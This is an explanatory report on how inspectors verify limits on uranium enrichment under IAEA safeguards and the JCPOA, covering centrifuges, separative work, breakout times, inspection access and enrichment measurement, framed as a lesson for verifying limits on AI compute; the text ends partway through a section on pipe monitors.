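# Verifying Limits on Uranium Enrichment, and What It Teaches About Verifying Limits on AI Compute

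## How uranium is enriched and what an agreement can limit

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, in uranium. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with 3% to 5% of that isotope, while a uranium bomb needs about 90%. The same machines can make either, so a state with a civilian enrichment plant already owns much of what it would need for a weapon. Agreements that limit enrichment let a state keep its plant but cap what it may do there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body affiliated with the United Nations, then check that the state stays within the caps. The fullest example is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. People who want limits on the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI)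 have since become interested in how such inspections work.

### Isotopes, centrifuges and cascades

Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning a neutron of any speed can split it. Both bombs and ordinary reactors depend on that property. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%.

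Enrichment plants separate uranium isotopes using uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine that is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when warmed. They store the solid in steel cylinders and feed the gas into centrifuges. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium.

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled tube, the rotor, that spins very fast in a vacuum. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) lists the dimensions of the main types. The IR-1, the basic Iranian machine, has a rotor 180 cm long and 10.5 cm across, and its wall moves at about 350 metres a second, roughly the speed of sound in air. The spin presses the heavier molecules harder against the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the length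 of the rotor strengthens the effect. The gas leaves in two streams, the slightly enriched product and the slightly depleted tails. In Glaser's model of a machine of this type, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is only 1.26 to 1.48 times as high in the product as in the tails, and the flow is only 4 to 13.5 milligrams a second.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that a single centrifuge cannot make reactor fuel in one step. Engineers therefore pipe many of them together into a cascade. Centrifuges connected in parallel form a stage, which lets the cascade carry more gas, and stages connected in series raise the enrichment. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes a reference plant in which each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2. Eleven such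 stages multiply it about 7.4 times, enough to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 5.05%. Four more stages on the other side of the feed point reduce the share in the tails, the depleted uranium left over, to 0.29%.

A cascade has more machines where the feed enters than at the top, because the amount of gas shrinks as it gets richer. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, models an ideal cascade of 164 machines, the size of the cascades then at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The modelled cascade has about 49 machines at the feed stage and 4 at the top.

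An operator can make weapon material with the same kind of machines that make reactor fuel, by piping the product of one set of cascades into the next. In a scenario that Goldston and colleagues worked out, cascades built to make 5% fuel raise uranium's enrichment from 5.05% to 33.6% on a second pass and to 94% on a third.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary classes uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched, and a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. Uranium at 20% or more is highly enriched, and the agency classes it as material for direct use in a bomb. Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses fuel at 19.75%, just under the threshold. Weapon-grade is a looser term for uranium at about 90% or above. Designers want the higher grade because it has a smaller critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. By Boyer's figures, a bare sphere needs 58 kg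 of uranium at 90% but 746 kg at 20%, and at 5% no sphere of practical size would sustain a chain reaction. Real weapons need less than the bare figure, because designers surround the uranium with material that reflects neutrons and compress it with explosives.

### Separative work

Kilograms are a poor measure of an enrichment plant's capacity because the effort needed to produce each kilogram depends on how enriched the product and the starting material are. A plant that makes ten tonnes of 4% uranium a year from natural uranium could make only about 270 kg of 90% uranium with the same effort. Engineers therefore measure effort in separative work units (SWU). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the idea goes back to 1941, when the physicist Paul Dirac assigned a "value" to a gas based on how far its isotopes are separated. The separative work a plant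 does is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in.

For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln( x / (1 − x) )

The function is zero at x = 0.5, where the two isotopes are evenly mixed, and rises towards either end. Depleted tails therefore have a value as well, since they too are better sorted than the feed. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, the separative work is

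P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed)

and the result, for masses in kilograms of uranium, is in SWU. The tails follow from the rest: no uranium disappears, so W = F − P, and whatever uranium-235 is not in the product must be in the tails.

Goldston and colleagues give an example that shows what the formula implies. They take 26.9 kg of uranium at 94% as the amount for one bomb, and make it first from 8 tonnes of natural uranium and then from 0.6 tonnes at 5%. They put the work at about 5,000 and 1,200 SWU. Working the sum through gives slightly lower figures:

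| Starting material | Value of feed | Value of product | Tails | Value of tails | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 kg at 0.71% | 38,963 | 65 | 7,973 kg at 0.40% | 43,738 | 4,840 SWU |
| 600 kg at 5% | 1,590 | 65 | 573 kg at 0.82% | 2,701 | 1,176 SWU |

The product in both rows contains 25.3 kg of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium.

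A state that holds enough uranium at 5% has thus done three quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach 94% for a bomb, because the plant has already removed most of the uranium-238. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 are contained in about 3,500 kg of natural uranium, 500 kg at 5%, 125 kg at 20% or 28 kg at 90%. The plant therefore removes three tonnes of uranium-238 to make reactor fuel at 5%, and less than half a tonne more to reach 90%.

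The exact share of the work done by each enrichment level depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. Boyer assumes tails at 0.3%, which requires less natural uranium but more work than a higher tails level would. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90% then takes about 6 tonnes of feed and 5,360 SWU, with 63% of the work complete at 3.5%, 91% at 19.75% and 97% at 54%.

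### Three ceilings and the breakout time

Glaser defines breakout as a state switching its enrichment plant to making highly enriched uranium for weapons as fast as it can, without trying to hide it. The breakout time is how long the state would then need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In its simplest form, this is the separative work still needed divided by the separative work the plant performs in a year. The work still needed depends on the size and enrichment level of the state's uranium stock, while the plant's yearly output of separative work depends on the number and type of its centrifuges.

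The JCPOA's *Annex I* limited Iran's enrichment level, its stock of enriched uranium and its centrifuges. For 15 years from January 2016, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. For the first 10 of those years, it would keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of them IR-1s, in no more than 30 cascades at Natanz. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Inspectors check the enrichment level with radiation detectors and laboratory samples, the stock by weighing cylinders and auditing the books, and the centrifuges by counting them and tracing the pipes.

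An agreement needs three ceilings because a cap on the enrichment level alone would leave the stockpile unlimited. Under a 5% cap, a state could legally accumulate tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, and every 600 kg would be enough for one bomb after the remaining quarter of the enrichment work.

A limit on the size of the stockpile alone would leave a different gap, because the state could enrich the uranium in it to any level. A stockpile of 300 kg of UF6 contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235, which is less than a third of what one bomb needs, and further enrichment cannot add to it. At 20%, the same 300 kg would contain about 41 kg of uranium-235, and nine tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade would already be done.

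With both of those capped, the state could still start from natural uranium, which did not count toward the JCPOA's stock ceiling. How fast it could enrich that uranium would depend on its centrifuges. A large commercial plant of the kind Goldston and colleagues consider performs 4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. In theory, it could do the 4,840 SWU in the table in under eleven hours.

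A cap on the number of centrifuges is also not enough by itself, because the time needed to make a bomb's worth of uranium depends on the starting material and the type of centrifuge. Boyer puts the capacity of each centrifuge at Natanz at about 1 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,060 of them would need eleven and a half months to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium, but only twelve weeks if they could start from a large legal stock enriched to 5%, and just over five weeks from one at 19.75%. Newer centrifuges have much higher capacities. Glaser estimates 40 SWU a year for the TC-12, a European machine of the 1990s, and 330 for the American AC100. A hall with 5,060 AC100s would have more than a hundred times the capacity that the JCPOA allowed.

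Under all three JCPOA ceilings, the permitted stock of enriched uranium would supply about a quarter of the weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and the rest would have to come from natural uranium. Enriching both to weapon grade would take roughly 4,000 SWU, or between nine and ten months of work for the permitted centrifuges at Boyer's rate.

That last figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Glaser estimates 2 to 3 SWU a year for the design on which the IR-1 is based, and at that rate the nine or ten months would fall to between three and five. Boyer inferred his lower number from Natanz's output in IAEA reports, and he noted that this output was below the optimum but that the operators were learning. A breakout estimate therefore depends partly on how well the centrifuges run, which the state knows better than anyone else. This is presumably why the JCPOA called for an agreed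 procedure to measure centrifuge performance before the ceilings took effect.

Other errors make the formula underestimate breakout time. It assumes a plant of ideal shape, whereas a state in a hurry would use the cascades it has. Boyer worked through such a case for Natanz as it stood in 2014, with 8,856 machines and about 8,400 kg of UF6 at 3.5%. His SWU figures imply about 80 days, but his step-by-step model took 117. The first pass, from 3.5% to 19.2%, took 104 days, the second, to 61%, took 11, and the last, to 91%, took 2. Goldston and colleagues found that makeshift connections at a commercial plant halve the production rate and cut the weapon-grade uranium obtained from a given stock to a sixth. The operator would also have to spend time re-piping first. These losses and delays matter a good deal for a small plant under tight ceilings, but they only extend a commercial plant's breakout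 from hours to days.

### What inspectors aim to detect, and how soon

A long breakout time is useful only if somebody notices the breakout while it is under way. The IAEA sets goals for how much missing or misused material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly. They should be able to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year, and of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium within a month.

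The IAEA bases these periods on its estimates of conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else.

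The goals are planning figures. IAEA (1985), a booklet on how the agency applies its safeguards, says they rest on technical and political judgement and consensus. The accompanying statistical standard was a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

The one-month goal looks slow compared with Boyer's model, in which the last two passes, from 19.2% to 91%, took 13 days together. An inspector who came once a month could find that the first weapon-grade uranium had already been made and removed. The pass before those two took more than three months, and limits on enrichment level and stockpile force a state to make it only after it has broken the agreement, when inspectors can see it. In commercial plants even the early passes are short, so Goldston and colleagues want instruments there that run without an inspector present and raise an alarm within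 hours.

### Correctness and completeness

The state gives the IAEA a declaration of its nuclear material, plants and activities. Inspectors check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is there in the stated amounts and at the stated enrichment levels, and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing the state had to list. A declaration can be correct but incomplete. For example, every cylinder at Natanz could match the records while the state ran an undeclared plant elsewhere.

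To verify correctness, an inspector needs good instruments and access to known places. Completeness is a claim about a whole country, so no measurement at a declared site can establish it. For a long time the agency did not try to verify it. According to the 1985 booklet, the IAEA's founding statute gave it no power to search for clandestine nuclear activity in member states, and inspectors could only check whether declared plants had unexplained flows of material to or from somewhere else. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the discovery forced a reassessment of this narrow reading, which the article considers ill-founded from the start. The result came in 1995, when, according to a U.S.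 Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this as both the agency's right and its obligation.

The limit of 5,060 centrifuges applies to all of Iran, but a count at Natanz covers only one site, so verifying the limit also requires checking for secret plants. A cap on the enriched uranium stockpile gives some protection against a secret plant, because the plant needs feed. Boyer modelled a secret site with 2,900 centrifuges, fed from a state's declared stock. The site would use 1,916 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.5% to make one significant quantity in 140 days. A state that kept to the JCPOA's 300 kg limit could divert only about a sixth of that,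 and would have to find or make the rest in secret as well.

### The terms for AI compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, and companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. AI compute is the computing power the chips supply, measured either in chips installed or in operations performed. Operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a model is the long computation that sets its internal values from data, and running it means using the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The size of a training run in FLOP is the number of chips, times the operations each one actually performs per second, times the seconds they run, much as separative work is centrifuges times capacity times time. People who want limits on AI compute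 look to enrichment because of this similarity. In both cases the product they worry about takes a large and calculable amount of work on specialised machines, the same machines have ordinary commercial uses, and a limit could apply to the machines or to the work. Inspectors have decades of practice in checking such limits on enrichment.

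## Agreeing what is declared and where inspectors may go

Before inspections begin, the state and the IAEA have to agree what the state will declare and where inspectors may go. They set this out in several layers of documents, from a top layer that covers the whole country to a lowest layer that covers a single plant in enough detail to list the instruments inspectors may use there.

### The legal basis

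The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for people who build such plants, lists three types of safeguards agreement. Most states with an agreement, including Iran, have a comprehensive one, which covers all nuclear material on their territory or under their control. States without nuclear weapons commit to accepting a comprehensive agreement when they join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. An item-specific agreement covers only the material or equipment it names. The states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have voluntary offer agreements, under which they list plants the agency may inspect and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

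Voluntary offers leave a large gap. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* summarises a meeting of plant operators, inspectors and officials hosted by URENCO, a European enrichment company. At the time, about three quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in plants in nuclear-weapon states that were outside international safeguards. Some operators whose plants were under inspection thought this unfair.

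A state with any of these agreements can add an Additional Protocol, which widens what it declares and where inspectors may go. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) sets out the main duties. The state declares every nuclear site, with a map and a description of each building. It also declares how much its uranium mines produce, and activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. The protocol also helps the agency look for undeclared sites.

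A special agreement such as the JCPOA can add further duties for one country, usually for a fixed number of years.

### Design information and Modified Code 3.1

For each plant, the state fills in a design information questionnaire. According to Durst and colleagues, the questionnaire covers the plant's purpose, location and nominal capacity, the layout of the equipment, the route the uranium takes, and the procedures for measuring and recording it. Inspectors then compare the answers with the building. They may visit before the builders pour any concrete, and later they walk through with the plans and look for features the drawings do not show. During construction they may visit every month or every quarter. The agency keeps treating a plant as usable until inspectors have verified that the essential equipment, such as the centrifuges and vacuum pumps, is gone or no longer works.

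There has been a long dispute over when the state must provide this information. Under the standard comprehensive agreement, it is due as early as possible before nuclear material enters the plant. A more detailed rule, Code 3.1, originally set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. A state could therefore build an enrichment plant and install all its centrifuges before it had to tell anyone. In 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked states to supply preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a plant or authorise its construction, a rule known as Modified Code 3.1.

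Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it would go back to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state cannot alter an agreed arrangement by itself. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant it was building at Fordow, near Qom. Iran considered the notice on time because no uranium had entered the plant, but the agency considered it long overdue.

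The JCPOA committed Iran to the modified rule for as long as its safeguards agreement remains in force, whereas the enrichment ceilings had expiry dates. Iran again stopped applying the rule in February 2021, and the dispute was still unresolved when Iran declared another plant, at Isfahan, in June 2025.

### Balance areas and the facility attachment

The IAEA uses the design information to divide the plant into material balance areas. These are parts of the plant where people can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves, and what is inside when the operator takes stock. They make these measurements at places called key measurement points. Durst and colleagues write that the operator typically proposes the boundaries, following models from similar plants and advice from the agency. An enrichment plant might have one area for receiving, storing and shipping cylinders, one for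 the enrichment process, one for weighing and laboratory work, and one for waste. Far more uranium passes through the process area in a year than is inside it at any moment, so inspectors concentrate on what crosses its boundary.

The boundaries can also protect secrets. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, a state may draw a special balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive technology, so that inspectors can check the uranium going in and coming out without studying the step itself. At a centrifuge plant, inspectors also need some access to the cascades, because an operator could misuse them without upsetting the declared balance. The operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it away without recording it, or could feed product back through the cascades to enrich it further, provided the records still matched at the end.

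How much inspectors see depends on the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany a safeguards agreement. These have a general part for the whole country, which includes Code 3.1, and a facility attachment for each plant. The IAEA usually drafts the attachment from an existing template, then negotiates it with the operator and the national authority. The attachment can specify which instruments inspectors use and how often, what data and samples they collect, and where they may put cameras. It also sets how the operator takes inventory and how the parties deal with differences between the amount a supplier reports shipping and the amount the operator reports receiving. Inspectors may therefore have quite different powers in practice at two plants, even under the same type of agreement.

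### The bargain over secrecy

Operators have good reason to keep inspectors away from centrifuges, because the design is a trade secret and a state that obtained it could build its own plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Delegates at the 2009 conference generally agreed that the design must remain a state secret. Staff of the enrichment companies and of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, must have security clearance from their host country, but IAEA staff have none. Friend also reported that some delegates asked how anyone could trust IAEA staff with sensitive information.

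According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, disagreement over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard inspection scheme for centrifuge plants for over a decade. The project began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, Euratom and the six countries that then had centrifuge technology: Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The participants disagreed even about the purpose of safeguards, with West Germany and Japan differing from the United States on whether inspectors should concern themselves with undeclared material and activities at all.

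Walker's account, based on released government files, shows how awkward the talks were even among partners. The British, Dutch and West Germans ran a joint centrifuge enterprise and tried to negotiate as a group. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch government would conclude its own facility attachment for the plant at Almelo. Walker accepts that the partnership may have delayed safeguards there, but he thinks the outcome was better than a separate Dutch deal would have been, because shared ownership itself gave some protection against proliferation.

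The project settled on what it called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, checking cylinders and records, but they can enter the halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. After two and a half years of study, Menzel reported in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that this was the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the non-proliferation treaty. According to a conference paper, *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the participants reached this conclusion on 4 February 1983, and the scheme was to apply equally to every holder of the technology. Equal treatment presumably made the scheme easier to accept, since no company would have to show more than its competitors did.

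As Durst and colleagues describe the practice, inspectors visit a cascade hall 4 to 14 times a year and typically get in within two hours of notifying the authorities. They look for changed pipework and for hidden points for feeding or withdrawing uranium. They don't need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts, which the casings hide anyway. The operator can agree a route through the hall and cover instrument displays that would reveal how the centrifuges run. Two hours is long enough to cover a display but should be too short to dismantle a rearranged cascade and restore the original piping.

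Inspectors check the piping against albums of reference photographs. The photographs contain sensitive details, so inspectors normally have to leave the albums at the plant, in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. Drawings are stored the same way. The state cannot swap a photograph without breaking the IAEA's seal.

Operators kept substantial limits on inspection under this agreement. Durst and colleagues note that plants generally do not allow video cameras in cascade halls, and that inspectors can seldom take gas samples there, although the agency's criteria provide for it. In some countries, inspectors cannot make unannounced visits at night, on weekends or on public holidays. This last restriction seems the most damaging, because operators know in advance when no inspector will come.

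The Additional Protocol contains a similar compromise, called managed access. A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect sensitive technology, but it must say so in advance and explain why. Inspectors must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is going on. If the restrictions prevent this, the agency can ask for another visit or take the matter to its Board.

### A modern scheme at Georges Besse II

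Georges Besse II, which the French company Orano runs at Pierrelatte in southern France, is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. It reached full capacity in 2016. Because France has nuclear weapons, the IAEA had no automatic right to inspect the plant, but it came under IAEA safeguards by designation in 2009.

The first scheme there followed the usual pattern. Inspectors came every month, and the operator had to keep every cylinder that had arrived or come out of the process since their last visit so that they could check it. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe the replacement in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*. The operator, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA had been developing it since 2008. The plant's own load cells weigh the cylinders as they empty into the cascades or fill up from them, and the operator passes the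 readings to a server in the inspectors' custody. Software then compares the uranium fed in with the product and tails coming out, so an undeclared cylinder feeding the cascades would show up as an imbalance.

The parties had to negotiate over secrecy here too. A continuous record of the weights could reveal commercial information and details of how the centrifuges perform, so the operator supplies a reading only every ten minutes. Because the plant is also highly automated and a possible target for cyberattacks, its engineers installed a one-way link that keeps malicious code on the inspectors' side from reaching the control system.

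The IAEA has used the new scheme since November 2020. It has suspended the monthly inspections, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders back. The yearly stocktaking and the unannounced visits continue. Inspectors use the visits partly to confirm that the data are genuine, because the readings come from the operator's equipment.

Vial and colleagues report that the IAEA now spends 60% fewer person-days inspecting the plant. The total saving is smaller, because Euratom's effort has not fallen and its inspectors maintain the computer system. The evidence comes from people involved in the scheme, who wrote after only a few months of use. More than a decade after the work began, they had still not quite finished the facility attachment.

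### How often inspectors come, and what it costs

Durst and colleagues describe two possible schedules for checking cylinders at a plant without such a system. Inspectors either come every month on an agreed date or make three to six random inspections a year at short notice. Visits to the cascade hall are additional. The operator also carries out a full physical inventory of the plant's uranium once a year, and the inspectors verify the result. At a large plant this may take ten inspectors five working days. The IAEA's guide, published ten years later, describes much the same pattern of monthly visits, random visits or both, with a full inventory each year.

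Under that guide, all the uranium that enters or leaves the plant should be available for checking, and inspectors should verify at least 20% of it, chosen at random. If they check one cylinder in five and a check always exposes a false entry, an operator who falsified the record of one cylinder would escape detection four times out of five, while one who falsified the records of ten would escape only about one time in nine.

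Random visits need a further precaution, because an operator could otherwise correct its books when the inspectors arrive. Usually the operator must record each inventory change in an electronic mailbox soon after it happens, for example within a day of filling a cylinder, and cannot take the entry back. The operator then keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time in case the inspectors want to check it.

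Delegates at the 2009 conference disagreed about whether random visits were an improvement. Friend reported that some thought deterrence would allow fewer inspections and so lower costs. Others preferred scheduled visits, which let inspectors verify all of the year's flow, and expected unannounced visits to waste a lot of time on site. The mailbox resolves part of the second group's objection, since inspectors can still choose among cylinders that have moved since their last visit.

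Enrichment plants take up only part of the agency's time. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, its director general, said its inspection work involved over 14,000 days in the field and more than 1,400 facilities. That averages about ten days per facility, while the yearly inventory at one large enrichment plant can take fifty inspector-days.

### What the JCPOA added

The JCPOA gave inspectors much more access in Iran than ordinary safeguards would have. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally until its parliament could ratify it. It also agreed to let inspectors enter all parts of the enrichment plants at Natanz for 15 years, every day if they asked, and to allow instruments that measure enrichment continuously and seals that transmit their condition electronically. Iran would issue long-term visas, provide working space at nuclear sites, and raise the number of approved inspectors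 to between 130 and 150.

Some of the monitoring began well before uranium reached an enrichment plant. It covered uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20 years. Diverting any of these to a secret plant would therefore risk discovery.

The agreement also had a procedure for places that Iran had not declared but where the IAEA suspected nuclear activity or a breach of the limits:

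| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The IAEA explains its concern and Iran responds | No limit |
| The IAEA requests access in writing, and the two sides look for a solution, which may be something other than a visit | 14 days from the request |
| The Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the agreement, advises on what Iran must do | 7 days |
| Iran does it | 3 days |

The 24 days start only with the formal request for access, so the whole process could take longer. This is much slower than the 24 hours' notice in the Additional Protocol, but the JCPOA kept the agency's rights under that protocol and added a deadline for settling a dispute if Iran objected. The JCPOA barred requests aimed at interfering with military activities, but it did not exempt military sites.

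The Joint Commission had eight members and could decide by consensus or by five votes. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the European Union had five votes between them, so they could overrule Iran even if China and Russia took its side. After the United States left in 2018, the other four would have needed the vote of China or Russia to overrule Iran.

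## Measuring how far uranium has been enriched

Inspectors have four ways to find the enrichment level. They can hold a radiation detector against a cylinder, send a few grams of uranium to a laboratory, fix a monitor to a pipe, or wipe dust off a surface. The methods differ in accuracy by a factor of up to about a hundred, and results take from minutes to weeks, so inspectors rarely rely on one alone.

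### Gamma rays from a cylinder

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays as it decays, and the most useful ones have an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy shows these as a peak. The height of the peak depends on the amount of uranium-235 whose gamma rays reach the detector, but the inspector wants to know what share of the uranium is uranium-235. In a thin layer, a lot of reactor-grade uranium could produce the same peak as a little weapon-grade uranium.

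Inspectors avoid this problem by measuring thick layers. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that only those from near the surface get out. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) puts the necessary thickness at about 1.5 cm for solid UF6. Any uranium deeper than that adds almost nothing to the count. Suppose each cubic centimetre contains n atoms of uranium-235, and the material weakens the gamma rays by a factor e^(−μz) over a depth z. Adding up the contributions from all depths gives

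count rate ∝ n ∫ e^(−μz) dz = n / μ

Uranium does nearly all the absorbing, so μ is proportional to the total number of uranium atoms per cubic centimetre. The count rate is therefore proportional to the enrichment, which is the fraction of uranium atoms that are uranium-235. If the UF6 were packed more densely, n and μ would rise by the same factor and the count rate would stay the same. An inspector can calibrate the detector on one reference sample and then measure the enrichment of any other thick layer.

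The steel wall of the cylinder also absorbs gamma rays, and the inspector has to correct for it. The IAEA gives the constants for a portable detector with a cadmium zinc telluride crystal. With no wall, this detector records one count per second for every 0.031% of enrichment, so uranium at 5% gives about 161 counts a second. A wall of 12.5 mm, typical for low-enriched UF6, lets through only 19% of the gamma rays. That leaves 31 counts a second, or about 9,300 in a five-minute measurement. To recover the enrichment, the inspector divides 31 by 0.19 and multiplies by 0.031, which gives about 5%.

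The enrichment result depends on the thickness of the cylinder wall, which inspectors measure on the spot with an ultrasonic gauge. An error of 0.1 mm in the thickness shifts the calculated enrichment by about 1% of its value. Rust, uneven steel or several coats of paint can make the gauge inaccurate. The curve of the cylinder can lower the reading by up to several percent, and mistaking Monel, a nickel alloy, for steel could cause a larger error.

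Gamma measurement is quick, and inspectors can do it without opening the cylinder. The IAEA's handheld detector, the HM-5, takes two minutes to measure low-enriched uranium and three to measure natural uranium. Larger portable detectors typically need five minutes. Inspectors get each result before moving on to the next cylinder, which makes gamma measurement the natural choice for checking many cylinders in a day.

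Its main weakness is that the absorption it relies on also limits how deep it can measure. A standard cylinder for enriched UF6 is about 76 cm across, and the detector measures only the outermost 1.5 cm of the contents. Inspectors can take measurements at several places to detect uneven filling around the outside, but however many they take, they can't detect uranium of a different enrichment in the middle.

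### Samples for the laboratory

For a more exact measurement, inspectors take a sample of 5 to 10 g of UF6 and send it to a laboratory with a mass spectrometer. The spectrometer gives the uranium an electric charge and passes it through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter particles more sharply. Detectors then count the two isotopes separately, so the result does not depend on a wall or on the thickness of a layer.

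The IAEA's target values describe how accurate each method should be under ordinary conditions. They are neither legal requirements nor the best accuracy a laboratory could achieve. The agency derives most of them from a database that covers more than 30 years and pairs operators' declared values with inspectors' measurements of the same material. According to Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024), in *International Target Values*, the agency used to revise the values about every ten years and now updates them as needed.

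The table gives some of the values for UF6. Each is one standard deviation as a percentage of the result, so about two-thirds of measurements should fall within it. The last column converts the figure for low-enriched uranium into percentage points at 3.67% enrichment, the JCPOA's limit.

| Method | Natural uranium | Low-enriched uranium | Margin at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld sodium iodide detector (HM-5) | 13.3% | 6.7% | ±0.25 |
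| Electrically cooled germanium detector | 6.1% | 2.7% | ±0.10 |
| Portable laboratory (COMPUCEA) | 0.3% | 0.25% | ±0.009 |
| Gas-source mass spectrometry | 0.14% | 0.07% | ±0.003 |

Each figure combines a random error with a systematic one. For the handheld detector on low-enriched uranium, these are 6% and 3%, which combine to 6.7% (the square root of 6² + 3²). Repeating the measurement reduces the random error but not the systematic error, which includes calibration errors. An inspector with this detector therefore cannot do much better than 3%, however long the count lasts.

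Suppose an operator fills a cylinder with uranium enriched to 3.9%, above the 3.67% limit. The handheld detector's reading would be about one standard deviation above the limit, which often happens by chance. Mass spectrometry would show the difference beyond doubt. Its larger source of error is sampling, because the IAEA allows a relative error of 0.1% for differences between samples, which is more than the spectrometer's own error. Even with both errors included, 3.9% is about fifty standard deviations above the limit.

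This accuracy takes time. The IAEA says sampling and analysis can take three weeks or longer for Iran, mostly because the sample has to travel to the agency's laboratories in Austria. In Boyer's breakout model, a state could finish the last two enrichment passes before the result came back. The agency also collects few samples. According to Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, it collected just over 700 samples of nuclear material in 2021 from all the countries where it works. It makes sense to save sampling for cases where a small difference matters or a gamma reading looks odd.

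COMPUCEA is a laboratory that inspectors can bring to the plant. For each sample, they dissolve about 5 g of the material in nitric acid, count the solution's gamma rays for 100 minutes in a container of fixed shape, and pass X-rays through the solution to measure how much uranium it contains. The result is about ten times as accurate as that of the best portable detector in the table, and nothing has to leave the country, but the inspectors have to do careful chemistry on site.

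Even a perfect laboratory analysis will give the wrong enrichment for a cylinder if the UF6 inside is not well mixed or if somebody swaps the sample on the way to the laboratory. The agency ships samples in sealed containers to guard against swapping.

### From CEMO to OLEM

Cylinders and samples show what a plant has already made. To detect a change in enrichment as it happens, inspectors need an instrument on the pipes that carry UF6 out of the cascades.

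The first such instruments could show only whether the gas in a pipe was above or below 20% enrichment, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. The Hexapartite project, the 1980s talks on inspecting centrifuge plants, had called for a device that could do this. Packer, in *Measurement of the Enrichment of Uranium in the Pipework*, reported that British and American teams expected to make the measurement in about 30 minutes, including setup. An inspector still had to bring the equipment to the pipe.

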